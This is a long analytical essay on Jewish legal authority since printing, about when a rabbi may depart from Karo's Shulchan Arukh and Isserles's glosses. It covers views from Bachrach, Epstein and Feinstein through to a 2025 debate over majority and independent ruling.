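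Print encouraged books with one author, a fixed text and an order that a stranger could follow. Venice's printers issued the responsa collection *Terumat ha-Deshen* in 1519 with an introduction and finding aids, which were new to such collections. But Morsel-Eisenberg compared the fifteenth-century German responsa that Italian presses printed in the sixteenth century and found that others were nearly as disordered as the manuscripts. The first Hebrew book printed in Poland, in 1534, was *Sha'arei Dura*, an old compilation on food laws with several authors and no clear sequence. Printing alone did not produce codes, and Morsel-Eisenberg gives as much weight to Karo's new way of organising the law and to the collapse of the old German communities, whose heirs in Poland could no longer learn local practice by growing up in it.

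Many people welcomed the books. The chronicler David Gans, writing later in the century, called the press more valuable than any wisdom or device since the creation of Adam. Luria's complaint was about how readers used the books. A student with a master's handwritten notes usually knew the master and could ask what he meant, but a student in Lublin who owned the Beit Yosef could not ask Karo, and could easily mistake the confident style of a printed page for agreement among scholars.

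Morsel-Eisenberg found that the form of a book also affected how rabbis received its contents. New methods of reasoning met strong criticism when they appeared in connection with the older compilation, but opposition faded when they appeared as glosses on the new code. This complicates Isserles's test, because it suggests that rabbis may have accepted a work partly because of its format, and not only because they approved of its rulings.

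The restriction on leniency did not apply to rulings that remained in manuscript, since a work that few people have seen has not spread among most Jews. A judge with proofs could therefore ignore a strict opinion in an unpublished notebook more easily than the same opinion in a famous book.

But an unprinted ruling could also weaken the authority of later ones. One limit Gudman gives on the rule of the latest authorities is that it applies only where they had seen the earlier opinion. If they had not, nobody can say that they considered it and rejected it. Suppose that three recent authorities permit a food, and a librarian then finds a manuscript in which a major medieval scholar forbids it for a reason none of them discussed. The three may still be right, but coming later no longer gives them much added authority. Asher had applied a similar test to a judge who overlooked a geonic responsum,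 asking whether the judge would have changed his mind if he had read it.

The answer takes judgment, because someone has to decide what a dead authority would have thought of an argument he never saw. Rava had warned his students that they could not supply his answers for him. The problem has persisted as scholars have continued to publish medieval manuscripts. Gudman discusses it in a separate part of his article, which covers the approaches of two leading twentieth-century decisors, Ovadia Yosef and the rabbi known as the Hazon Ish.

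### What the codifiers said for themselves

In his introduction to the Shulchan Arukh, Karo defends the book mainly by its usefulness. He wanted scholars to be able to answer questions about the law at once, without stammering. He divided the book into thirty parts so that readers could study one a day and finish the book every month, and he hoped that young students would learn it by heart. The frontispiece of the 1574 edition advertises the volume as small enough to carry in a jacket and study while travelling.

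Judah Loew would have found this appalling, but he assumed a judge with a Talmud, a good teacher and plenty of time. Many rabbis had none of these. Abraham Rappaport, an Italian rabbi, recorded that a decree from Rome in 1553 had the books of the oral law burned across Italy, and that he saw the fire in Venice himself. He kept the anniversary as a day of mourning. Telling a rabbi in such a place to work everything out from the Talmud would not have helped him much when someone in his town needed a ruling by Friday on whether a chicken was fit to eat.

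Gilat argues that Karo never meant the Shulchan Arukh to stand alone. In the Beit Yosef, Karo had criticised earlier abridgements because nobody could learn a law properly from them, and Gilat takes the Shulchan Arukh to be a digest and index to that larger work. A judge who used it this way would find the rule quickly and then read the sources behind it, which meets most of Judah Loew's objection, though the judge would still have to accept the result of Karo's count. The introduction to the Shulchan Arukh also invites a less demanding use, in which a scholar answers at once without looking anything up.

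Karo's case for uniformity was stronger against Luria than against Isserles. If two judges in one town each rule from their own reading of the Talmud, they may give opposite answers to neighbours with the same question, and the neighbours cannot tell which judge has read it better. Luria's belief that both answers may be true does not solve this problem. The problem matters less if each country follows its own recent authorities, as Isserles wanted, because people in the same place then live under the same rule.

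Neither man's book circulated quite as he had planned. Gilat points out that the rabbis who attacked the Shulchan Arukh did more than anyone to make it final. Their glosses added the missing customs, and their commentaries restored the Talmudic sources and rival opinions, so that communities in Poland and Germany could use it too, not only those in the East. Karo's pocket volume grew to more than eight large ones. Gilat says a reader today can find in it forty-nine reasons to permit a thing and forty-nine to forbid it. An old rabbinic story says God taught Moses the law in this way.

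## Ruling against the Shulchan Arukh since it became the standard code

Once rabbis across the Jewish world were consulting Karo's code with Isserles's glosses, they had little reason to keep arguing about whether such a code should exist. They argued instead about what a judge may do when he has studied the Talmud behind the relevant ruling and concluded that the ruling is wrong.

### When a ruling of the code counts as settled law

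Yair Bachrach, a German rabbi of the later seventeenth century, left judges very little room to rule against the Shulchan Arukh. He held that a judge makes an error in settled law if he contradicts one of its rulings that the classical commentators accepted without dispute. For Ashkenazic Jews, who follow the German and Polish tradition, the same applies to an opinion that Isserles cites with approval against Karo. Later judges knew Bachrach's view from the Pitchei Teshuvah, Abraham Eisenstadt's nineteenth-century digest of responsa, which Lamm and Kirschenbaum cite.

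Who keeps the money depends on how the judge's error is classified. Suppose Karo rules that a certain form of guarantee is invalid and no commentator objects, but a judge finds good proofs in the Talmud and makes the guarantor pay. If this were only an error in weighing opinions, the payment might stand. Bachrach treats it like overlooking a Mishnah, so on his view the verdict is void and the guarantor gets his money back.

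According to Lamm and Kirschenbaum, late medieval scholars in the Sephardic tradition, which began in Spain, had already tended to treat a contradiction of Maimonides' code as an error in settled law. It is awkward to give every opinion of Isserles the same status, as if it were a Mishnah, because one of those opinions, in his own gloss, allows a judge with compelling proofs to dissent from the decisors.

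Under Bachrach's condition, a paragraph of the Shulchan Arukh becomes settled law only if the scholars who came after Karo examined it and did not object. Karo's name alone is not enough. This protects the public from one author's mistakes, provided that the commentators really checked. It also means that a ruling is no longer settled once a new commentator objects to it.

Commentators can also miss a mistake. The code records a custom of not drinking wine in the days before Tishah be-Av, the fast that mourns the destruction of the Temple. *Drinking Wine During the Nine Days* (Leibowitz, 2010) reports a lecture by Daniel Sperber, a historian of Jewish custom at Bar-Ilan University, who argued that the whole passage rests on a misreading of the Palestinian Talmud. Sperber concluded that one could call the practice a mistaken custom, but he still advised people to keep it as a way of sharing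 in the mourning. *A mistake in the Shulhan Arukh*, a class notice from Machon Shilo, traces another ruling to a misquotation of the Palestinian Talmud and claims that the law should be the opposite.

Both charges concern the Palestinian Talmud, whereas Maimonides and Asher gave final authority to the Babylonian one. Even if the critics are right, they have shown only that a codifier misread a source, not that his ruling contradicts binding law. Bachrach could answer that later scholars accepted the ruling, so its origin no longer matters. Sperber advises keeping the custom anyway, so he nearly agrees with Bachrach, at least about practice.

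The codes also changed how much weight a rediscovered manuscript carried. Bleich (2019), in *The Role Of Manuscripts*, finds little doubt that before the definitive codes, rabbis readily treated older legal manuscripts that came to light as decisive. On Bachrach's view, rabbis must weigh a newly found manuscript against a ruling that generations of commentators have not overturned.

### Certain law or a way out of doubt

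Many Sephardic communities accepted Karo himself as their authority and still call him Maran, "our master." Their rabbis disagree about what this acceptance meant. The communities may have accepted his rulings as correct, or they may not have known who was right and needed a way to decide.

Sperber, in *On How to Lean toward Leniency*, lists decisors who took the second view, including Yosef Hayyim of Baghdad, a leading authority of the late nineteenth century. He refers readers to Ovadia Yosef, a twentieth-century Sephardic chief rabbi of Israel, for more sources. In a passage Sperber quotes, Yosef adds that a disagreement among decisors always remains a matter of doubt. Yosef says the Torah's rule of following the majority covers only certain cases, which do not include disagreements among decisors.

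Sperber first describes this understanding of Karo's authority as generally accepted, but later concedes that it is much disputed. Neriah Gafni and Yitzhak Yosef, Ovadia Yosef's son, have argued against it at length, partly over the meaning of a passage in Karo's introduction to the Beit Yosef. They hold that Karo's rulings are absolute and leave no doubt.

For example, Karo might forbid a food under a rabbinic rule when several medieval authorities had permitted it. If his ruling is certain, the food is forbidden, but if doubt remains, a rabbi may be able to permit it because people can ordinarily be lenient when in doubt about rabbinic law. Sperber values this flexibility and thinks that admitting uncertainty strengthens halakhah.

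But people can bind themselves to a rule they adopted out of doubt. Two merchants who cannot agree on the value of a horse may ask a third man to set the price and promise to accept it, and the promise still binds them if he was guessing. A Sephardic community may have accepted Karo in the same way. If so, the doubt explains why it needed him but does not free its rabbis to depart from him. To settle this, a historian would have to find out what the communities agreed to. Karo's introduction cannot answer that question, because he wrote it before they had agreed to anything.

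### Whose doubt is it?

In civil law, rabbis also asked whether a dispute between authorities itself puts the law in doubt, or whether the law is in doubt only when the judge is. Abraham, in *Autonomy and Authority in Halakhic Ruling*, finds the first view in a responsum by Israel Isserlein, the fifteenth-century Austrian authority. Two people claimed property whose ownership depended on a dispute among great scholars. Isserlein asked who could testify that the law follows one side or the other, and he had the claimants divide the property. He does not seem to have considered that the judge might work out which scholars were right. Isserles adopted the ruling in a gloss, adding that if the property cannot be divided, the stronger claimant prevails.

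Shabbetai Kohen (1621–1661), one of the main commentators on the Shulchan Arukh, reached a different result in a treatise on seized property. He contrasted disputes among later authorities with questions that the Talmud leaves unresolved with the word *teiku*. Nobody can ever answer a *teiku* question, so the doubt about it dates from the Talmud's completion. But a judge can settle a dispute among later authorities from the Talmud, from the decisors, or even by his own reasoning, so doubt arises only when a judge tries to decide the case and cannot. Another court may still succeed later, because "everything depends on the judge before whom the case comes."

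If two neighbours claim the same barrel of oil and neither possesses it, each gets half under Isserlein's rule. Under Shabbetai's theory, the judge first studies the dispute, and if he reaches a conclusion, one neighbour gets the whole barrel. The theory also matters if one of them carried the barrel home before the hearing. Some authorities held that a person gains nothing by seizing property after its ownership has become doubtful. Shabbetai could accept that and still let the neighbour keep the oil if the judge could not decide, since the neighbour took it before there was any doubt.

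Abraham considers whether Isserlein had in mind only a judge with no opinion of his own, which would remove the conflict. He admits that the plain wording is against this and that rabbis do not usually read it that way. The code therefore contains a rule based on the assumption that judges cannot decide between great authorities, though one of its leading commentators assumed they can.

Shabbetai also held that a judge who knows the truth should not rule by the majority, and in one case he followed Maimonides against most medieval authorities. Abraham illustrates the principle with a story about Jonathan Eybeschutz, an eighteenth-century commentator on the code's civil law. A gentile asked him why the Jews, whose Torah tells them to follow the majority, did not join the majority religion. Eybeschutz replied that the rule applies to people in doubt, and the Jews had no doubt about their faith.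 Similarly, nobody who knows that a piece of meat is kosher would forbid it because most butchers in the town sell non-kosher meat.

The comparison makes certainty look easier than it is. An owner who knows where a piece of meat came from learns nothing more about it from the number of butchers, but a judge who disagrees with twenty scholars about a difficult passage does learn something from their number, because at least some of them read the passage carefully and may have noticed what he missed. He can still conclude that they were wrong, but he needs better grounds than if he had been the first to read it.

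### The power to erase a paragraph

Jacob Emden (1697–1776), a German rabbi, wrote that in matters of Torah he showed no favour even to men a thousand times greater than he was, and pointed out their errors. In the same responsum, which Abraham quotes, Emden says that nobody is fit to decide the law unless he could, if necessary, "uproot and erase a clause" of Karo's code. He had this remark from his father, Tzvi Ashkenazi, who attributed it to Moses Lima, who wrote the Helkat Mehokek.

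The Helkat Mehokek is a standard commentary on the code's marriage laws, so the remark comes from one of the scholars who helped to establish the code. It sets a test of competence. A rabbi who could never reject a paragraph, whatever he found in the Talmud, has not really judged the paragraphs he accepts, since he would have accepted wrong ones just as readily. A rabbi who passes may still seldom reject a paragraph, as Maimonides seldom disagreed with Alfasi. But most working rabbis would probably fail this test, and Emden's remark does not help a town that has only an ordinary rabbi.

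Elijah of Vilna (1720–1797), known as the Vilna Gaon, gave his student Hayyim of Volozhin a similar instruction. Hayyim reports it in a responsum disagreeing with a teacher, apparently Raphael Kohen. In the printed text, the Gaon warned him not to show favour when he ruled. The book *Aliyot Eliyahu* quotes the same responsum with further words that extend the warning to the decisions of "our masters" who wrote the Shulchan Arukh. Abraham says that the printed edition left these words out, and in a later lecture, *Learning and Halachic Rulings*, he claims that somebody censored them.

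Even the shorter version supports a student who has proofs against his own teacher, which was Hayyim's situation. Only the longer version mentions the code, and it is reliable only if the later book preserved the responsum accurately. The Gaon's notes on the Shulchan Arukh add some support. In his note on the gloss where Isserles divides disputed property, the Gaon refers to the Tosafists, who elsewhere on the same page allow a judge to decide between authorities for himself. But Abraham concedes that the reference is unclear and may be to another part of their discussion.

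Ezekiel Landau, the rabbi of Prague in the Gaon's time, sharply opposed Solomon Luria's claim that a scholar in any generation could settle disputes the Talmud had left open. Abraham thinks hardly anyone now would imagine settling such a dispute by proofs.

### A lung on the eve of a festival

A story about Avraham-Abush, the rabbi of Frankfurt in the Gaon's time, shows what a ruling against the code could involve. Sperber takes it from Judah Leib Maimon's book on the Gaon. On the eve of a festival, the town's slaughterers asked Avraham-Abush about a defect in an animal's lung, since some lung defects make the meat forbidden. Isserles and the other Polish authorities were strict about this defect. A poor slaughterer stood to lose a lot of money, and the other members of the rabbinical court wanted to follow Isserles.

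Avraham-Abush looked for grounds to permit the meat, argued the law with his colleagues, and finally ruled it kosher. They asked how he could go against Isserles. He answered that after his death he would rather argue the case in the heavenly court with Isserles than with the slaughterer. The slaughterer was a simple man who would accuse him of ruining his business before a holiday, and he would be hard to answer. Avraham-Abush was sure he could reach an agreement with Isserles once he had laid out his arguments.

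People told much the same story about Shmuel Salant, a nineteenth-century rabbi of Jerusalem, but in that version Karo joins Isserles in heaven and the owner of an ox replaces the slaughterer. The repetition suggests that at least one version is a legend. The story is better evidence of what later rabbis admired than of what happened in Frankfurt.

Sperber explains that a rabbi who wrongly permits meat has sinned against God, and the Day of Atonement can atone for that. A rabbi who wrongly forbids it has harmed another person and must also satisfy him. Eliezer Fleckles, a rabbi in Prague, recorded the same argument in a responsum, with a pun on Rabbi Tarfon's lament for his donkey. The Hebrew for "your donkey," *hamorkha*, resembles *humra*, a stringency. Tarfon expected to lose his donkey because he had been too stringent and had forbidden a cow that was fit to eat.

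This is nearly the reverse of Isserles's advice not to be lenient where the widely accepted books are strict. Someone who follows that advice treats stringency as the safe choice because it avoids a possible sin, whereas Avraham-Abush also considered the slaughterer's loss. But he left out the families who bought the meat, who all ate forbidden food for the festival on his word if he was wrong. His argument works only because he had studied the question and believed that the meat was kosher. Otherwise, pity for the slaughterer would have justified compensating him but not selling the animal.

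Emden complained more broadly that Ashkenazic Jews kept their added stringencies more carefully than biblical law. He warned that a person who forbids what is permitted will end by permitting what is forbidden.

### Epstein's return to the Talmud

By the middle of the nineteenth century, rabbis who wanted to follow the Shulchan Arukh had trouble determining what it required. Broyde and Pill (2020), in *Setting the Table*, describe the dozens of commentaries and related works that had grown up around it. Rabbis had come to depend on many of these works, so using the code meant dealing with their disagreements too. Karo had written the code to spare readers from working through a similar mass of books. Bachrach's rule also applied to fewer rulings, because it protects only those that the commentators did not dispute.

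Yechiel Mikhel Epstein, a rabbi in the Russian Empire who died around 1908, responded by restating the law from the beginning. He called his work the Arukh HaShulchan, a play on the title of Karo's Shulchan Arukh ("set table"). Epstein never fully explained his method, so Broyde and Pill, who teach law at Emory University, tried to infer it from his decisions. They analysed more than two hundred rulings in which he reaches a definite conclusion, all from the part on daily prayer, the Sabbath and festivals, which they consider his most extensive and complete. For each, they traced the earlier dispute, recorded Epstein's decision and his reasons, and identified which of ten principles had guided him.

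They describe him as "a fiercely independent halakhic decisor." He did not think earlier rabbis' opinions bound him and preferred to rule directly from his own understanding of the Talmud, so he often disagreed with even his most important predecessors. But he rarely rejected a practice that had broad rabbinic support, even when he thought the other rabbis were wrong. He also respected customs that the Talmud did not require, and some that were in tension with it.

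In a simplified example, Karo forbids a household task on the Sabbath because of how a medieval scholar understood a Talmudic passage. A judge with these commitments studies the passage and concludes that the Talmud permits the task. He does not treat Karo's ruling as decisive by itself, so he looks at how other scholars have read the passage. If they are divided, he follows his own reading and permits the task. If almost all of them agree with Karo, he will usually leave the prohibition in place.

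If the Talmud supports both readings equally well, the judge turns to the rules for cases of doubt, which are generally strict about biblical law and lenient about rabbinic law. Before ruling, he looks at how ordinary Jews behave and whether they could keep the rule in their circumstances. Broyde and Pill stress this last step because Epstein thought of halakhah as something real people had to practise. Epstein also gave some weight to mystical teachings and to the religious value of doing more than the law demands.

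Epstein and Bachrach agree more than their reputations suggest. Both usually leave a ruling alone when later scholars have accepted it. They differ over rulings that remain in dispute, where Epstein relies on his own reading of the Talmud. Bachrach defers to undisputed rulings because he considers a verdict that defies one void, while Epstein seems to defer out of respect for tradition and out of prudence, which allows exceptions.

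Two hundred rulings are a far better sample than the single responsum on which Washofsky tested his theory of precedent. But Broyde and Pill present them as illustrations of Epstein's principles, so they cannot show how often he departed from the code. If one of those principles favours independence and another favours consensus, a reader can explain almost any decision afterwards by choosing whichever fits. The reasons Epstein gave in each case are the main protection against this. The sample also contains no lawsuits, so it is poor evidence of how he would have told a judge to handle a disputed guarantee.

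Israel Meir Kagan (1838–1933) dealt with the same confusion differently. In his Mishnah Berurah, a commentary on the same part of the Shulchan Arukh, he kept Karo's text in the middle of the page and weighed later authorities' opinions about it. Broyde and Pill devote a chapter to comparing the two men's answers to four questions, and they had already drawn the contrast in an article, *Building the Set Table* (2019).

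In deciding whether to permit the household task, a judge following Kagan's method would ask which commentators had agreed with Karo, which had objected, and how much weight each deserved. He would learn a good deal about how risky it was to permit the task. But if the commentators had all relied on the same medieval misreading, he would be less likely than Epstein to discover it. A judge following Epstein's method might instead misread the passage himself and give too little weight to those who had read it better.

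Kagan's Mishnah Berurah soon became an authority itself. Abraham mentions a letter in which the Hazon Ish, a leading decisor of the next generation, compared the book to an instruction from the chamber where the Sanhedrin had sat. But the Hazon Ish disagreed with it in many places in his own books. Abraham gives more weight to this practice than to the letter, and remarks that the Hazon Ish had no power to appoint anyone to the Sanhedrin. He also tells how the scholar Gedaliah Nadel brought the Hazon Ish a difficulty and was told, "Do what you think." On this account, a follower who merely obeys the Hazon Ish's books is not following his example.

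### Feinstein on rulings that Heaven would reject

Moshe Feinstein, the leading Orthodox decisor in the United States after the Second World War, published the first volume of his responsa, Iggerot Moshe, in 1959. His introduction starts from the worry that scholars of recent generations do not meet the Talmud's standards for issuing rulings, so their conclusions may not match the law as Heaven knows it. That worry might have led him to defer.

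Feinstein concludes that they must rule anyway. In the translation Sperber gives, a rabbi has to study the Talmud and the decisors as well as he can, seriously and with fear of Heaven. What then seems right to him counts as the truth for the purpose of ruling, and he is obliged to say so. He will be rewarded for the ruling even if Heaven disagrees with it. As proof, Feinstein cites a town in the Talmud whose people were rewarded with long lives for following Rabbi Eliezer on a point where the accepted law was against him.

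If Feinstein is right, even a modest rabbi must reach his own conclusion. Mere permission to judge independently would let him copy the code with a clear conscience. Aryeh Leib ha-Kohen, an eighteenth-century commentator on the code's civil law, had given a reason similar to Feinstein's. Lamm and Kirschenbaum quote him as saying that God gave the Torah to be decided by human reason, even where the result is not true in an absolute sense.

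But Feinstein limits this freedom to questions on which there is no universal ruling. His example of legitimate disagreement is that some places follow Maimonides and Karo while others follow the Tosafists and Isserles. He therefore treats the Shulchan Arukh as containing a continuing dispute between Karo and Isserles, which helps a rabbi who wants to choose between them on the merits. The introduction gives much less help to a rabbi who dissents where Karo and Isserles agree and everyone has followed them. Feinstein uses the town that followed Rabbi Eliezer, and so ignored the accepted law, only to show that God rewards an honest ruling that turns out to be mistaken.

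### Counting rabbis in 2025

Abraham distinguishes formal authority, which must be obeyed even when it is wrong, from the authority of an expert, and he grants Karo's Shulchan Arukh only the latter. The Torah's command not to deviate from the judges' instructions covers only the Sanhedrin and the judges ordained under it, so a qualified rabbi who finds a mistake in the code can reject it without breaking that command.

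Abraham's exception for a community's contract with its rabbi seems to cover a Sephardic community that has accepted Karo as its authority, even though Karo is dead and cannot be asked what he meant. A rabbi who serves such a community may therefore owe its members Karo's rulings, for the same reason that he owes them the hours he agreed to work. The distinction means that he does not disobey the Torah by ruling against Karo, but it does not release him from that agreement.

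Abraham also denies that a rabbi can avoid deciding a question by passing it to someone greater. He describes a man who answered questions for Mishmeret STaM, an organisation concerned with the writing of Torah scrolls and other sacred texts. The man knew in advance how Rabbi Nissim Karelitz would rule on a certain question, and that Rabbi Wosner would rule differently, so choosing whom to ask would have meant choosing the answer. Abraham thinks the man should have studied the matter and decided it himself, and used the rules for doubt only if he could not.

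Abraham is harsher about judges on permanent rabbinical courts who conclude that a woman's marriage was never valid but will not free her unless the leading sages agree. Such a judge receives a salary to decide cases, he says, and may not make the woman suffer because of his fear. Someone who writes a responsum holds no such office and may make his answer depend on others' consent. But if other courts refuse to recognise the judge's ruling, the woman may still be unable to remarry in her own community, and Abraham passes quickly over this reason to hesitate.

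In November 2025, rabbis argued over a more ordinary case. Jonathan Muskat, in *Depth, Independence… And Humility*, describes a post by Yoni Rosensweig about a caller's question. The caller had asked about drinking wine poured by a non-religious Jew, and Rosensweig studied the sources and permitted it. The caller objected that this was surely a minority opinion and that most rabbis were stricter.

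Rosensweig replied that many of the strict rabbis had probably never studied the question from the beginning, but had inherited a stringency, followed their community's instinct, or chosen what looked like the safe answer. He said he had read the medieval and later authorities closely and drawn his conclusion from them, so he did not accept that he was choosing a minority view. He considered the number of rabbis on each side secondary. He cited his teacher Nachum Rabinovitch, who based his conclusions firmly on the classical sources but often failed to win wide acceptance for them.

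Rosensweig is right to distrust a simple count of rabbis, because a hundred who repeat one man's ruling do not provide a hundred independent reasons to believe it. But he offers no evidence about how many of the strict rabbis had studied the question. Some may have read the same sources as carefully as he did and found his interpretation unconvincing. The caller could not tell which rabbis had done this and which were copying, and he could not easily check Rosensweig's reading either.

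Muskat found the post compelling and agreed that a decisor needs the courage to rule by his own understanding. But he called this "only part of the story," and his title lists humility alongside depth and independence. Yosef Hayyim of Baghdad had described one way to combine the three. In the introduction to his responsa, which Sperber quotes, he praises the decisor who searches the books of every earlier and later authority, including minor and living writers, for their views on a question. If one of them examined it in depth and agrees with him, he is no longer judging alone. Rosensweig could do this without counting the rabbis who merely repeated the prohibition, but he would have to answer those who studied the wine question and still forbade it.

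## Where the two sides really disagree

Rosensweig's caller asked why one rabbi's reading should outweigh the practice of many stricter rabbis. The answer depends on four questions that both sides tend to conflate: whether the law has a single right answer, whether a judge should understand his ruling or only get it right, who counts as competent, and how much agreement among many books proves. A rabbi's position on one of these questions doesn't commit him to a position on the others.

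### One true answer or several

Lamm and Kirschenbaum connect a judge's freedom to his view of legal truth. If every question has one correct answer, a judge who errs falsifies God's will, so a conscientious judge will be afraid to use much discretion, but if several answers can be valid, he can use it more freely. They concede that the evidence for what rabbis believed about this is mostly indirect, because the great halakhists were practitioners, not philosophers of law.

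Sefer ha-Chinnukh, a medieval work that explains the commandments one by one, clearly states the first view. Its author writes that when two groups of scholars are about equally wise, the larger will be right more often than the smaller. In the fuller quotation in Abraham's *Majority in a Religious Court and in General*, he adds that a few sages need not give way to a crowd of ignoramuses, even one as large as the people who left Egypt. He makes an exception for the Sanhedrin, where nobody compares the two sides' wisdom, because the Torah fixed the number of judges and requires following the majority. He also tells a person who thinks the majority is wrong to follow it anyway, so he does not rest the rule entirely on the majority's accuracy.

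Lamm and Kirschenbaum find the source of the opposite view in the story of the oven of Akhnai, in which Rabbi Eliezer's colleagues overruled him about an oven. He supported his ruling with miracles, including moving a carob tree and making a stream run backwards, but his colleagues did not accept them as proof. Rabbi Jeremiah explained that they could ignore even a heavenly voice that sided with Rabbi Eliezer, because God had already given the Torah at Sinai, with an instruction to follow the majority. The prophet Elijah later told a sage that God had laughed at that moment and said, "My children have defeated Me."

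Nissim of Gerona used this story to defend judges who follow their own reasoning. In another sermon, which the blog Mevakesh Lev (2022) quotes in English, he added that God commanded people to follow the scholars of each generation. Aryeh Leib ha-Kohen's and Feinstein's appeals to human judgment support the same view.

Yet Nissim says that the majority in the oven dispute held the opposite of the truth, so he must think there was a true answer. Aryeh Leib contrasts human reason with what is true for the "Separate Intelligences," the bodiless minds of medieval philosophy. Both men deny that a judge must find the absolute truth, but not that it exists. Luria went further when he wrote that incompatible opinions are all true. So did the rabbis in a Talmudic passage that Lamm and Kirschenbaum quote. In it, a student hears some scholars call a thing clean and others call it unclean, and asks how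 he can ever learn Torah. The rabbis tell him that one God gave all these opinions. Lamm and Kirschenbaum group Nissim with Luria as pluralists, which hides this difference.

The Talmud also contains a practical ruling that looks pluralist. After a dispute about when the time for the afternoon prayer ends and that for the evening prayer begins, the editors conclude that whoever acts on either opinion has acted validly. Abraham reports that later authorities disagreed about how far this goes. Some required a person to keep to one opinion all his life. Others let him change from day to day, as long as he did not say both prayers in the disputed period on the same day, and a few thought that strict law allowed even that. If only one opinion can be true, a man who alternates is praying at the wrong time on some days. But the editors may simply have been lenient because nobody could resolve the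 doubt.

The link between believing that the law has one true answer and restricting the judge is weaker than it looks. Lamm and Kirschenbaum took it from the scholar José Faur's account of medieval Islamic law, in which one school thought that a judge uncovers a justice that already exists and another thought that his ruling creates the law. They acknowledge that they are assuming it applies to Jewish law. Ibn Migash, who worried about mistakes, had a reason to copy the geonim, since they were more likely to have found the right answer, while Shabbetai Kohen had a reason to reject a majority that he believed had missed it. Judah Loew is the hardest case for the theory, because Lamm and Kirschenbaum themselves say he believed in a body of law fixed in advance, to which judges must conform, yet he preferred the judge who reasons and errs.

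A belief in several valid answers can also support either side. It led Luria toward independence, but if two rulings are equally valid, a judge can follow his town's existing practice without giving up any truth, and he avoids causing a quarrel. Abraham reports that Nissim asked why an elder who is sure the Sanhedrin has erred must obey it, even though he expects that obeying will break the law and damage his soul. Nissim answered that the unity of the law and obedience to the sages matter more. According to Israel Drazin, the early fifteenth-century Spanish philosopher Joseph Albo thought that majority rule exists to prevent division and so binds even a wiser judge.

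As Washofsky points out, reading more theory is unlikely to show which view most rabbis held. He proposes studying what decisors did in actual cases. A useful example would be a rabbi who thinks a certain food is forbidden but lets his family eat it at the table of a neighbour whose own rabbi permits it. If he treats the other rabbi's ruling as valid, and not just as an excusable mistake, he is acting as a pluralist. But this alone would not show whether he should follow earlier judges in his own rulings.

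### What understanding is worth

Judah Loew preferred a judge who reasons his way to a mistake over one who copies the right answer without understanding it. Ibn Migash seems to have thought the reverse. Someone asked him whether a man who did not know the Talmudic sources might rule from the books of the geonim. In the responsum, which Abraham quotes at length, ibn Migash answers that this man is more fit to rule than many self-appointed judges, because he relies on a great and expert court, while most of them understand neither the Talmud nor the geonim.

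Abraham argues that the two agreed in principle. Both accepted that there are right answers and mistakes, and both would have kept unqualified people from deciding for themselves. In his view, they differed only about how many of their contemporaries were qualified.

That accounts for much, but not all, of the quarrel. Suppose a competent judge knows he is right eight times in ten when he reasons and nine in ten when he copies. Judah Loew would tell him to reason. Ibn Migash argued entirely from the danger of mistakes, so by his argument the judge should copy. Abraham concedes that ibn Migash never explicitly says that independent ruling is worth an error.

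Abraham also finds support for such a trade in Asher ben Yehiel. A judge who faces two disagreeing authorities could always fall back on the rules of doubt, which leave the money with whoever has it. Asher lets him decide instead, though he may be a lesser scholar than either of them, and Abraham infers that deciding for oneself must have a value that justifies the risk. But accuracy alone could explain Asher's permission. The rules of doubt apply however good the other party's proofs are, so a judge whose proofs are usually right may well make fewer mistakes by ruling on them. He also cannot avoid the risk by deferring to a great scholar, because the two great scholars disagree.

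Abraham's religious argument doesn't depend on accuracy. The rabbis of the Talmud debated whether study or action is greater, and concluded that study is, because it leads to action. Abraham takes this as praise for a life in which a person acts on what he has worked out for himself. On this reading, someone who analyses the Talmud but looks up his practical answers in a code has separated study from action.

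Neither Judah Loew nor Abraham says how much error this would justify, though it should presumably be less in a lawsuit, where the judge's mistake harms a litigant.

The two sides disagree partly about whether judges who work things out err more often than judges who copy earlier rulings, which nobody has measured. A researcher could give both groups disputes that closely resemble decided ones except for a single important fact. Copying should do well where the cases match and badly where they don't. The results would be hard to score because, as Abraham says of courts in general, people rarely learn afterwards who was right, apart from a few cases in which something like a DNA test turns up. The researcher could at least count uncontroversial blunders, such as applying a rule to a situation that its author had excluded. The rest of the disagreement is about values, and two people who agreed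 about every error rate could still disagree about those.

### Who may depart, and who decides

Almost everyone in the dispute gives a competent judge more freedom than an incompetent one, so a great deal depends on the standard of competence. The geonim set a fairly modest one in a responsum that Abraham quotes, about a case in which each side had a responsum by a different gaon. They answered that a judge "considered great for his time" should follow whichever seems right to him and ignore the litigant who relies on the other. Ibn Migash set the standard so high that, in his view, nobody of his day was competent to rule from the Talmud without the geonim.

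Abraham thinks some of this caution comes from confusing two tasks: contradicting all of one's predecessors and choosing between predecessors who disagreed. Ezekiel Landau rebuked a rabbi for disputing the medieval authorities, but took for granted that later scholars could decide between them. Choosing calls for less self-confidence, because the judge has at least one great scholar on his side.

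A court of three can vote instead of measuring each judge's competence. According to the notes in Sefaria's annotated translation of the Shulchan Arukh, two judges prevail over a third who is much more learned, provided they have heard his reasons and still disagree. Yeshiva.co's *Following the Majority When the Minority Is More Knowledgeable* reports that most authorities agree, but the *Sha'ar Mishpat*, a commentary on the code's civil law, contains an objection. If the court is valid only because the third judge is an expert, how can the other two rule against him? Jewish Virtual Library's *Majority Rule* adds that some geonim and medieval authorities preferred a wiser minority to a less learned majority.

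The Mishnah has a procedure for a scholar who will not accept the vote. *Erroneous rulings*, a chapter in a collection edited by Hanina Ben-Menahem, Arye Edrei and Neil Hecht, describes how this "rebellious elder" took his dispute to a court at the entrance to the Temple Mount, then to one at the entrance to the Temple Court, and finally to the high court in the Hall of Hewn Stone. If the high court ruled against him, he could go home and continue to teach his opinion. He became liable to the death penalty only if he ruled that people should act on it. Zeira of Jerusalem held that the court could forgive him, as parents may forgive a rebellious son. Other sages refused to allow this, so that disputes would not multiply in Israel.

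According to the same chapter, the elder's crime was undermining the court, not simply being wrong about the law. It also finds an exception in the tractate Horayot, where a scholar must not follow the high court if it has made an obvious and objective mistake. The exception is hard to apply, because the scholar who thinks a mistake is obvious may be the only person who sees it. While the high court existed, it could at least settle what people should do in the meantime, but no later body had that power over all Jews. Asher's condition that a judge's proofs must convince his contemporaries partly solves this problem, but he does not specify how many or which of them must agree.

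A majority of rabbis cannot settle whether a judge may rule independently. Abraham accepts that most decisors may oppose independent ruling, but points out that someone who doubts that their number binds him on other questions has no reason to let it bind him on this one. An independent judge has a similar problem, since he relies on his own reading of the sources to show that he may rely on it. Abraham concedes that the decisors' custom carries decisive weight in practice, and asks only for somewhat more independence than rabbis now exercise.

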